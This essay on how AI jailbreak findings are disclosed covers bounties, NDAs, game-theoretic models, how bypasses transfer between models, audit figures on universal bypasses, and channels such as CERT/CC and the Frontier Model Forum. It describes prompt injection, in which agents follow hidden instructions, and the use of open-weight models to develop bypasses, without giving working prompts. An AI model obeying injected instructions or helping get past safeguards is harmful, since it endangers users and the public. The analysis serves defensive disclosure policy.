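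Repeated contact isn't always enough, however. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading labs before release, has personal contacts at others too. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Rich Barton-Cooper of the research training programme MATS and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, describes the results as uneven. It reports that the labs listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, choose their own timetable and don't guarantee to act. A tester that needs a lab's cooperation for its next project may also find it hard to punish that lab by publishing.

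### What finders want

The payoff of 1 for publishing stands for several motives that vary widely between people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list attention, the wish to force a quick fix, and retaliation, which is the punishment that the repeated game relies on. They cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft flaws as a warning of what happens when a vendor makes excessive legal threats or goes back on its commitments.

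Other finders dislike the restrictions. When OpenAI opened a bounty for biological bypasses of GPT-5.5, users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that it silenced participants, gave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and left everyone outside the programme with no responsible way to report. One wrote that the subject was very much in their area of interest, but "signing an NDA [non-disclosure agreement] in this area is a lot to ask". Forum comments don't show how many capable people stayed away, but at least this commenter had relevant skills and hesitated because of the contract.

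Money also influences finders, and it doesn't have to come from the lab's bounty. The pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, probably the best-known publisher of bypasses, told VentureBeat in *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* that he did contract work, including some red teaming (attacking a system at its owner's request to test it). He said AI companies or their partners had contacted him and were "quite impressed", but he didn't believe any government or private contractor had tried to buy bypasses from him. Published bypasses advertise a finder's skill to companies that hire red teamers, so a finder like Pliny may earn more by publishing than by accepting a confidential bounty.

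In this game, even a perfectly honest lab can't persuade a finder to report if publishing is worth more than 3 to him. The lab would have to offer more, or publishing would have to become less attractive to him, for example because of the harm he expects it to cause.

Pliny usually publishes at once. According to SecurityWeek, he made the disputed claim to have broken Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In July 2026, however, he withheld a bypass that he claimed was universal.

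The game doesn't include the option of announcing a bypass while withholding the method. A finder who does this can get some of the attention that publication brings without giving attackers anything to copy. The lab can fix the flaw only if the finder also reports it privately or the lab finds it independently. Customers and other researchers can't check the claim, and the June dispute showed that a finder and a lab may disagree about whether a bypass is real even when the finder has gone public.

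### The terms labs offer

In early August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any specific route for reporting bypasses.

| Route | Who can use it | Bounty | Can the finder publish? | Can he tell other labs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and similar weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | Findings are under an NDA | Unclear |
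| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI vulnerability programmes | Bypasses excluded | No | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |

OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's bars participants from discussing bypasses outside the programme without its express consent, "even resolved ones". Neither clearly lets a finder warn a second lab whose model has the same weakness. In the game, these terms would count as an indefinite gag, though the finder gets paid if the lab accepts the submission.

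Anthropic's cyber programme comes much closer to dealing fairly with finders than its weapons programme does. Quartz (2026) reported the plan for it on 1 July, after the suspension of Fable 5 in June, and it runs on HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes. Participants sign no NDA but are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is so much more open than the weapons programme because of outside pressure, since Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle cyber reports. The timing makes this plausible. Severity may also be part of the explanation, because a leaked method for getting weapons instructions could do harm that no later fix would undo.

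They also write that a finder who isn't accepted into a bounty, or won't sign, has nowhere safe to report a weapons bypass. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic. In the 7 May 2026 version of its general bounty policy, the company offers no rewards for bypasses but gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to the software programme within three business days and to keep the finder updated, but it is much less clear whether those promises cover someone who emails a bypass.

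Finders face the same uncertainty about legal protection. Anthropic's policy includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. Looking for harmful outputs can violate a lab's terms of use, and a policy that puts bypasses out of scope doesn't make clear whether the promise covers someone who looks for them.

Anthropic controls the timing of disclosure even for ordinary software flaws. It says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to anyone until it gives written permission. The policy sets no deadline for granting permission. Researchers are free to report similar flaws they find in other companies' services, but apparently shouldn't tell those companies that Anthropic has the same problem.

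Google excludes bypasses from its vulnerability programme on the grounds that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers that people use the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these tools, a thumbs-down button with a few categories and a form for reporting illegal content, which warned that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer. Peng and colleagues showed that a lab can often block one technique and its close variants quickly, though Google may be right that the deeper weakness takes years to fix.

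SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal bypass, with screenshots of severely harmful answers about weapons, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's account, and he may not know what the company did with his report. In the game, a finder who hears nothing will draw the same conclusion whether SpaceXAI ignored the bypass or fixed it without telling him.

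Published safety ratings don't reveal these differences well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index, although Google excludes bypasses and the other two pay for some. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

A lab may also have a legal motive for not answering bypass reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a developer who documents its model's risks creates a record that could later help people sue it for negligence. An unanswered email leaves less of a record than a graded report. OpenAI seems to worry about liability, since in April 2026 it testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. But there is no direct evidence that any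 lab ignored a bypass report for this reason.

### Paying for silence

A bounty can keep reports coming even if the finder never gets to publish. Suppose the lab suppresses the finding but pays the finder b, in the same units as the other payoffs, and keeps 5 − b. The finder prefers this to publishing if b is more than 1, and the lab prefers it to fair dealing if b is less than 2. At b = 1.5, the finder gets 1.5 and the lab gets 3.5, so both do better than under immediate publication. The game doesn't include the public, who learn nothing about the finding.

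Payment reduces how much the finder has to trust the lab, but the finder still has to trust the lab to pay. Labs grade submissions themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and they have a reason to grade harshly because they like to say that their models withstood outside testing. If the lab rejects a valid submission, it keeps the full 5, and the finder has to stay silent without being paid. With b = 1.5, the lab will pay honestly at δ ≥ 0.3 if finders always learn about wrongful rejections, but δ must be at least about 0.63 if they learn of only a quarter of them.

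Anthropic has acknowledged another reason to pay well, which is that a malicious finder without a legitimate buyer may turn to the black market. The company's early bounties for bypasses were invitation-only. A later one offered up to $15,000 for a new universal bypass of safeguards that Anthropic hadn't yet deployed.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models bug bounties in which the participants may also be attackers. A company and several hackers search for the same flaw. If a hacker finds it first, he can either report it for a reward or misuse it. Hackers differ in how much they would gain from misuse, so in the model a reward leads those who would gain less to report the flaw instead.

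By that comparison, $15,000 isn't an especially large reward. According to the same paper, Google offers $101,010 for the most serious kind of flaw in its search engine and paid $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, an average of roughly $24,000. A larger reward would attract more finders motivated by money. It would do little to divert someone who wants a weapon for ideological reasons, which is the person the biological safeguards exist to stop.

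Rewards can also make the remaining attackers try harder. In the model, each player's chance of finding the flaw first is his own effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a constant for the difficulty of the search. As an invented example, suppose an attacker would gain 100 from the flaw, each unit of effort costs him 1, and the other players' effort plus the constant comes to 64. His best choice is 16 units, which gives him a 16/80, or 20%, chance. If the company relies on its bounty and cuts its own search, so that the 64 falls to 49, his best choice rises to 21 units and his chance to 21/70, or 30%. Security can still improve overall, as the paper finds, because some of the other attackers have become reporters.

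The paper also finds that a safe harbour can reduce the company's payoff, and that more participants can make a bounty less attractive to it. These results suggest why a lab with nothing to hide might still prefer a small, vetted programme with restrictive terms. They don't mean that the public would be worse off with a safe harbour or more participants.

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, reach a related conclusion with a different model, in which ethical and malicious hackers race to find severe flaws. When a private bounty is by invitation, the vendor does best by inviting fewer hackers than the number of attackers it expects, but more as that number grows. A bounty raises the vendor's expected profit under the conditions they identify, partly because ethical hackers are the first to find more severe flaws, and partly because hackers must report privately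 to be paid, which spares the vendor an uncontrolled publication.

Ethical hackers in this model value reputation as well as money, and the best bounty depends on how much reputation they gain by reporting. An NDA that bars finders from ever discussing their work would therefore take away part of their reward, and the lab would probably have to pay them more to get the same effort.

Gal-Or and colleagues also recognise that private reporting leaves users unaware of flaws while they are still exposed to them. The faster the vendor can fix flaws, the less this matters, and the less the vendor gains from controlling disclosure. When fixes are nearly instant, the bounty still helps ethical hackers find flaws before malicious ones do, but secrecy protects users for hardly any time. A lab that can fix a hosted model in a day would therefore have little use for a years-long NDA, provided the fix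 is complete.

Neither model includes the central choice in the repeated game. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* assumes that the company fixes a reported flaw immediately, and in both models the finder can count on the reward. The models are useful for deciding how much to offer, but not for predicting what happens after finders stop believing the offer.

### The case for confidentiality

Labs have a good reason to demand silence before a fix, because a published method for getting weapons instructions could do serious damage in the hours before the lab blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are among the strongest critics of the current NDAs, agree that a powerful bypass isn't safe to post openly.

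There is also a reasonable case for some secrecy after a fix if the fix is only partial or other labs' models share the weakness. Anthropic's draft severity scale counts discoverability towards the overall rating, so a finder's silence can lower a bypass's official severity. This makes sense as a measure of risk, but it also means a lab can lower the severity rating by requiring the finder to stay silent, which is a good reason to have someone outside the lab check the rating.

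Participants sometimes ask for secrecy. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to a powerful model to look for flaws in important software. Techzine quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the partners asked for confidentiality because they didn't want attackers to target them. Anthropic later loosened the agreements so that partners could share findings with other companies, regulators, the media and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure standards. The findings were software flaws rather than safeguard bypasses, and the account is Anthropic's own. Still, the change shows that a lab can start with strict terms and relax them once the early danger has passed.

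None of these arguments supports hiding the bare fact that a finder reported a flaw and the lab fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They would also let finders notify governments and any other lab with the same problem, and they want an independent clearinghouse to manage this eventually. In the repeated game, their proposal would give finders most of the credit that makes fair dealing worth 3 to them and would make breaches easier to notice, while attackers would learn little they could use.

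Software security practice gives labs little justification for silencing finders indefinitely. NDAs have become common in software bounties too, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who think this is eroding the older custom of keeping flaws secret only for a limited time. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, doesn't see why researchers would sign such a contract just to report a company's flaws when the company may never pay them.

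### Flaws that a lab can't fix

Private reporting depends on the lab doing something useful with the report. The April 2025 essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that labs can't do this for prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. According to the essay, blocking one such prompt achieves almost nothing, because another will appear, often on the same day. Announcing that the flaw is "fixed" then gives users a false sense of safety.

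The essay compares prompt injections to malware. When a new virus appears, security companies share a digital fingerprint of it as widely and quickly as they can, and everyone expects more to follow. Nobody reports each virus privately to Microsoft and waits for a fix to Windows. The essay proposes reserving private disclosure for design mistakes in a particular agent, which its maker can correct, and publishing the rest so that users can see the risks they are taking.

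Some evidence suggests that bypasses can be almost as plentiful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Reporting bypasses in such a model one at a time would indeed be nearly pointless, and a finder might do more good by telling the public that the safeguards are weak.

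The other two models in that research apparently held up better, and 0DIN counted far fewer old bypasses that still worked on Fable 5 than on Claude Opus 4.7. A report can make a lasting difference to a well-defended model, particularly if the lab uses it to block a whole family of techniques rather than one prompt.

Publishing a bypass helps potential victims only if they can act on the information. Someone who learns that his AI assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection can stop giving it access to his email. If a model will help make a weapon, the likely victims have no settings to change and may never have used the model. Publishing a working method would therefore do almost nothing for them while greatly helping attackers, especially if the lab can't fix the bypass. A finder who concludes that a dangerous bypass is unfixable can still warn the lab, the government and the public about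 it without explaining how to use it.

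## How does one lab's announcement affect other labs?

If a bypass also works on other companies' models, announcing the fix can expose those companies to attacks before they have repaired the weakness, while silence may leave them unaware of it for months. A private warning usually does less harm than either, provided the lab is willing to help its competitors and they act on the warning.

### Why bypasses transfer

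Bypasses found on one early chatbot often worked on others, which is called transfer. In 2023 researchers built attack prompts on two small open models and tried them on larger commercial ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) puts the success rates at over 45% on Claude 1 and GPT-4 and over 85% on GPT-3.5. Labs have added a lot of protection since then, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

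Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, investigated why a bypass that works on one model can also work on another. They suspected that a bypass exploits a flaw in how a model represents a request internally, so two models that represent requests in similar ways should share the flaw.

The researchers ran 10,329 attack prompts on each of 20 open-weight models and scored ten answers to each prompt for harmfulness. They used the average score to measure how strong the bypass was on that model. To measure how similar two models were, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then checked how much the two lists overlapped.

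The more alike two models were, the better a bypass's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Every very similar pair shared bypasses, and so did some dissimilar pairs. The researchers then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. This made the two more alike internally, and bypasses transferred better, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

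An attacker can therefore use an open-weight model as a stand-in for a hosted one. If he reads a general description of one lab's bypass, he can develop variants on his own computer, where no lab can see his failed attempts or ban him, and then try only the best on a second lab's service. The study tested models without the classifiers that some labs add to their hosted models, so a prompt that gets past a model's training may still fail on the service.

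### What transfers between today's leading models

The best recent measurements come from FAR.AI's July 2026 audit. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for bypasses, mostly adapted from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer, on hosted models from four companies. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The $14,000 figure in the table comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

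| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Universal bypasses among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert hadn't tailored the 500 combinations to any model. Of these, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, a total of 616, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. At least half of the expert's bypasses that worked on Gemini therefore also worked on Grok. None worked on the other two models, a difference that an average transfer rate across the industry would hide.

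Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be breakable despite the zeros, because the audit left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. These attacks are more expensive but work better against strong defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal bypass that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual prices.

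Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them because they expected labs to have blocked the widely circulated prompts. In their experience, the underlying idea transfers. A lab that publishes the idea but withholds the prompt may therefore protect other labs less than it expects. A private warning should also explain the idea, because a rival that receives a single prompt may block only that prompt.

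Better safeguards in one domain may not help in another, even on the same model. The expert's combinations included ten universal bypasses of Grok 4.3 in the biological domain and none of Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

Labs also differ in what they do after a warning. Barton-Cooper tested one technique on 23 models from seven providers and reported it to the affected labs he could reach. Some fixed the problem, while others kept releasing vulnerable models.

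These differences affect how much harm an announcement can do. Someone who can find a universal bypass of Grok 4.5 for $58 gains little from reading about another one. An announcement is more dangerous to a lab that shares the weakness but whose safeguards stop most attackers from finding a bypass on their own. The two labs that did best in the audit may therefore have the most to gain from warning each other.

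### Silence, publication or a private warning

A made-up example compares the first lab's options. The lab has completely fixed a bypass that has a 0.5 probability of working on a second lab's model. If it works there, it causes 1 unit of harm a day while few people know about it and 20 a day once it is public. The second lab would take 200 days to find the bypass on its own, and needs 14 days to fix it after hearing about it.

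| First lab's choice | Calculation | Expected harm at the second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.5 × 200 × 1 | 100 |
| Publish immediately | 0.5 × 14 × 20 | 140 |
| Warn the second lab privately, with a 5% chance of a leak | 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 140 | 13.65 |

The 7 in the last row is the harm if the warning stays private (0.5 × 14 × 1). The calculation assumes that any leak happens on the first day and is as damaging as publication.

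Publication shortens the exposure but makes each day worse. Let h be the daily harm while the bypass is little known and H the daily harm once it is public. Publishing is better than silence when

0.5 × 14 × H < 0.5 × 200 × h.

The 0.5 cancels, which leaves H/h < 200/14, or about 14.3. Immediate publication is therefore better than silence only if it multiplies the daily harm by less than about 14. Here the factor is 20, so silence is better. The probability of transfer changes the size of the difference between the two options but not which is better.

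The private warning is far better than both, and it remains better than silence unless the chance of a leak exceeds about 70%. Telling more labs increases that chance. If each of ten labs independently has a 5% chance of leaking the warning, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, and the expected harm at each lab rises to about 60. With 24 labs, a private warning would be slightly worse than silence.

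A vague announcement could do less or more harm than full publication. Suppose it raises the harm to only 5 a day. If the second lab can still work out what to fix in 14 days, the expected harm is 35. If the lab needs 60 days because the announcement is vague, the expected harm is 150, which is worse than publishing everything.

The table leaves out a further harm from silence, which is that an attacker who fails on one model will probably try others, according to FAR.AI's summary. Suppose the first lab's fix drives some attackers to the second lab and triples the harm there to 3 a day. Total harm under silence is then 300. Publishing, at 140, becomes better than silence because it now raises the harm by a factor of less than seven. A private warning would result in a total harm of about 27.

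The calculation also assumes that the second lab acts once it knows. In May 2026, testers found that a public bypass for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a lab ignores public information, a private message may not prompt a fix either, and the 14 days in the example could become 200.

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publishing the results without the operational details. It tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and announced the leaderboard on 29 July, so SpaceXAI had at most 16 days' notice. Attackers can use the leaderboard to see which models are easiest to break, but customers and governments can also use it to put pressure on the companies that make them. Because the weaknesses belonged to known classes of attack with known defences, the benefit of that pressure could plausibly outweigh the harm of helping attackers.

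### When the second model has open weights

If the second model has open weights, its developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. If those copies stay useful to attackers for a year, the exposure lasts 365 days whether or not the developer knows about the bypass. With the other numbers unchanged, the ranking of the options changes.

| First lab's choice | Expected harm from existing copies |
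|---|---|
| Say nothing | 182.5 |
| Publish immediately | 3,650 |
| Warn the developer privately, with a 5% chance of a leak | About 356 |

Silence is now the best option for the old copies. Publication doesn't shorten their exposure, so it increases the total harm whenever it increases the daily harm. A private warning risks a leak without protecting anyone who uses these copies.

A warning can still help the developer train its next model and protect its hosted service. In this example, the warning would have to prevent at least 173 units of harm through these two uses to make up for the risk of a leak. Other companies may host the same model, and each would need to add its own classifier.

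The table exaggerates the danger of publishing a bypass that works on an open-weight model, so it isn't a reason never to publish one. An attacker who has stripped out the model's guardrails, or downloaded a copy without them, has no use for the bypass. If the harm is already 20 a day because attackers do this, the total is 3,650 under all three options, and publication makes no difference. Publication mainly helps people who can copy a prompt but wouldn't find or run an altered model. The first lab should therefore consider how much easier the bypass makes misuse of the open model, not just whether the bypass works there.

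### Would a lab warn its rival?

In the hosted example, a private warning reduces the expected harm by about 86, from 100 to 13.65. The first lab receives very little of this benefit. If it counts 5% of the harm at its rival as its own, the warning is worth about 4.3 to it, and it will send one only if the burden of doing so is smaller than that.

Warning a rival lab takes staff time, because engineers have to describe the technique without revealing too much about their own safeguards and then answer the rival's questions. The lab also admits that its own model was vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's concern about liability applies here too, since a dated warning is evidence of what both companies knew and when.

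A lab that has fixed a bypass may gain if its rival remains vulnerable, which would give it a commercial reason to stay quiet. Customers who care about safeguards might switch to the lab with the fix, and a public ranking makes the difference easier to advertise. An outsider who finds the bypass doesn't have this commercial reason, but the confidentiality terms of a bounty may stop them from telling the rival lab.

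The first lab also has self-interested reasons to care more about harm at its rival. Many businesses use models from several companies and would want all of them repaired. A serious incident at one lab could also lead to rules that restrict the others. If these reasons raise the share of the harm that the first lab takes into account from 5% to 20%, the warning becomes worth about 17 to it.

Reciprocity could also make warnings worthwhile. Suppose two labs each find one bypass per period and can warn each other. A lab loses c = 2 by sending a warning, which saves the recipient 10 if the bypass transfers. Bypasses transfer half the time, so receiving a warning is worth B = 5 on average. If either lab fails to send a warning, the exchange ends permanently.

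A lab that keeps quiet saves 2 now but gives up a net benefit of 3 in every later period. With δ as its discount factor, as in the game with finders, it continues to send warnings if

c ≤ δ(B − c)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to c ≤ δB.

With these numbers, δ has to be at least 0.4 to sustain the exchange of warnings. Silent patching makes that harder because a lab can't easily tell when its rival has withheld a warning. If it notices only a quarter of these cases, the required δ rises to about 0.73.

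The exchange also works badly between unequal labs. If only one in ten of the weaker lab's bypasses works on the stronger lab's model, B falls to 1 for the stronger lab. That lab loses 2 with each warning it sends, so reciprocity gives it no reason to take part, however patient it is. The audit suggests this is realistic, since hundreds of bypasses of Grok and Gemini failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Reciprocity can therefore support exchanges between well-defended labs while leaving out the labs that most need the warnings. Those labs could still receive warnings through a clearinghouse or, if they belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through an agreement like the one it has brokered among its members.

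Early notice of a flaw can become a competitive advantage. According to a complaint on the blog flak, the internet company Cloudflare attracts customers by boasting that it receives advance notice of software flaws, which strengthens its claim to even earlier notice, while other companies may be too small to qualify. The same could happen in AI if a few large labs warned only each other and then advertised their faster fixes.

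### One date for several labs

Once several labs know about a bypass, a coordinator might want to give one lab ten days to fix it and another sixty, but it can publish only once. Cavusoglu and colleagues studied this problem for software vendors that share a flaw. They found that when the best policy gets every vendor to release a patch, the common grace period falls between the periods the coordinator would have set for each vendor separately, so the coordinator doesn't simply wait for the slowest one. They also found that, with several vendors, even the best policy can't ensure that all of them release a patch.

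For a dangerous bypass, a disclosure deadline works well only if the slow lab is very likely to meet it. Suppose a lab is certainly vulnerable and would take 90 days to fix the bypass without a deadline. At 1 unit of harm a day, waiting for the fix results in 90 units. If a 30-day deadline persuades the lab to finish on time, the total falls to 30. If the lab still takes 90 days, and harm rises to 20 units a day once the bypass is published on day 30, the total is 30 + (60 × 20) = 1,230. The deadline is therefore better than waiting only if the lab has more than a 95% chance of meeting it. Project Zero published about 4.5% of its reports without a patch, a rate that would barely meet this threshold.

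A shared embargo is easier in one respect when labs host their own models. Outsiders can't see the changed safeguards, so a lab that finishes early can deploy its fix at once and hold only the announcement until the agreed date. Its users don't have to wait for slower labs.

When companies disclose on a shared date, outsiders also can't tell which ones were slow to fix the problem. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling* quotes grsecurity, a project that strengthens Linux against attack, as giving this as one reason it refuses to take part in embargoes. The labs could address the objection by publishing, once the embargo ends, the dates on which each lab received the warning and deployed a fix.

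### The early fix for KRACK

The dispute over KRACK in 2017 shows how one party's quiet fix can put others at risk. The researcher Mathy Vanhoef had found weaknesses in WPA2, the standard that protected modern Wi-Fi networks. The weaknesses were in the standard itself, so they affected nearly every Wi-Fi device, regardless of manufacturer.

In mid-July, Vanhoef notified the companies and projects whose products he had tested, including OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system. He suggested a fix and proposed an embargo until the end of August. When he realised how many products were vulnerable, he brought in CERT/CC, which notified a wider group of vendors on 28 August. The embargo was extended to October.

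OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, had objected to holding back a finished fix for a month. As a compromise, Vanhoef let the project patch the flaw without explaining what the patch was for. OpenBSD released it on 30 August, almost seven weeks before the public announcement on 16 October. Vanhoef later regretted the compromise, because someone could have rediscovered the flaw by reading OpenBSD's patch while most other products were still vulnerable. He couldn't tell whether anyone had exploited KRACK, so the known damage was to trust between the parties.

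OpenBSD had a reasonable defence. Its developer Stefan Sperling said the project had kept to the original six-week agreement and that Vanhoef had approved the release. He also argued that secrecy would have left OpenBSD's users exposed to any insider who misused the information, and that OpenBSD did not know who the other insiders were. This second argument became stronger as CERT/CC notified more organisations.

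An AI lab that patched early would reveal less than OpenBSD did, but an attacker who uses the same bypass on several models would notice when it stopped working on one. The attacker might guess that somebody had reported it and hurry to use it on the other models before their labs fixed it. Labs that share a warning could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand whether each may deploy its fix as soon as it is ready. Waiting until every lab is ready would hide the fix for longer, but it would leave the faster labs' models vulnerable in the meantime.

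Vanhoef decided to notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, others now usually leave the project out of embargoes, although it never technically broke one. Excluding a party prevents another early patch only if that party doesn't learn of the flaw some other way. In 2018 de Raadt spoke publicly about a processor flaw that was under an embargo OpenBSD hadn't joined. Colin Percival, a former FreeBSD security officer, wrote a working exploit within a couple of hours, which made the embargo pointless.

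## Through what channels do labs and researchers coordinate disclosure?

By December 2026, someone who knew of a bypass affecting several companies had alternatives to contacting each one separately. The largest American labs could warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Anyone could report to CERT/CC, directly or through a newer tool called FLARE-AI. The US government had also opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, though it was designed for flaws in ordinary software.

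| Channel | Who may report | Who is told | What becomes public | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other members | General progress updates | Members have exchanged collections of bypasses, but the Forum gives no figures |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Companies whose products seem to be affected | A notice describing the flaw and naming the products | A 2025 notice about two bypasses |
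| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Organisations the reporter chooses | Nothing directly, though recipients may publish | A demonstration version, released in July 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Government, industry and outside finders of software flaws | Companies and agencies that need the fix | No publication rules in the launch announcement | Was taking in software flaws at launch, but officials gave no figures |

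### Sharing among the largest labs

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, explicitly including bypasses, as well as threats from particular attackers and dangerous new capabilities.

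Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a lab can test its own model against a bypass that a rival reported, or use the bypass to generate training data that fixes the same weakness. Using the information in a sales pitch would presumably break the agreement. This restriction makes it somewhat easier for a lab to admit a weakness to its competitors.

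The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. It omits how many bypasses they shared and how soon after discovery. The timing matters because a lab that hears of a bypass months late has been exposed the whole time.

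A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check what members have promised or how the Forum enforces it, if at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. Even a yearly count of warnings sent by each company would help, because reciprocity depends on labs noticing when a partner has stopped contributing.

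An independent finder can't submit anything to this channel. He can report to one member, but that member doesn't have to tell the others.

### CERT/CC and a bypass that affected eight services

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) now accepts some reports about AI as well as software. In 2025 it handled two bypasses, reported by David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle, that worked on many chatbots with almost no change in wording. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by one bypass and seven affected by the other. The affected services include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek.

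CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, which it lists as the company behind Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five 50 days' notice, Meta 38 and X 17. Copilot is also among the affected services, but its maker, Microsoft, isn't in the list of notified companies.

According to CERT/CC's notice, various companies sent statements and changed their services, but the notice includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek considered the reported problem an ordinary bypass rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC marked DeepSeek "not affected" by one of the bypasses, although the same notice lists it among the affected services. Every other company's status is "unknown".

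CERT/CC warned several competing labs before publication, including some outside the Forum, and credited both finders. But customers couldn't tell from its notice which models were still vulnerable, so a lab that had fixed its model within a week looked the same as one that had ignored the warning. As a result, labs faced little visible pressure to fix the problem.

The notice also describes each technique in a few sentences. Publishing that detail is easier to defend because CERT/CC considered the bypasses "of low severity on their own". CERT/CC would need to publish much less about a bypass that reliably got a model to help with biological weapons.

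### One report for many recipients

Many AI researchers have never heard of CERT/CC, and telling every affected organisation directly is tedious. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, so coordination is mainly lacking between rival labs.

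FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is the group's attempt to fix this. Users answer at least six questions and can answer more to add detail. The tool creates a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on which model is affected. The user decides who receives the report, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

Researchers can report a bypass through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to manage its cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists from CERT/CC and a related AI security team review the report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers as well as companies that have built products on the model. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, as they would for a software flaw, and publish a notice like the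 one from 2025.

When FLARE-AI came out on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Its creators had tested prototypes by asking security researchers to report real flaws they had already found, and then clarified the wording and added some options. They haven't yet measured whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up fixes. It should make the right people much easier to reach, but it can't make a lab act on a report, which the 2025 notice suggests may be the harder problem.

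### The US government's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, verify them, and help develop and distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

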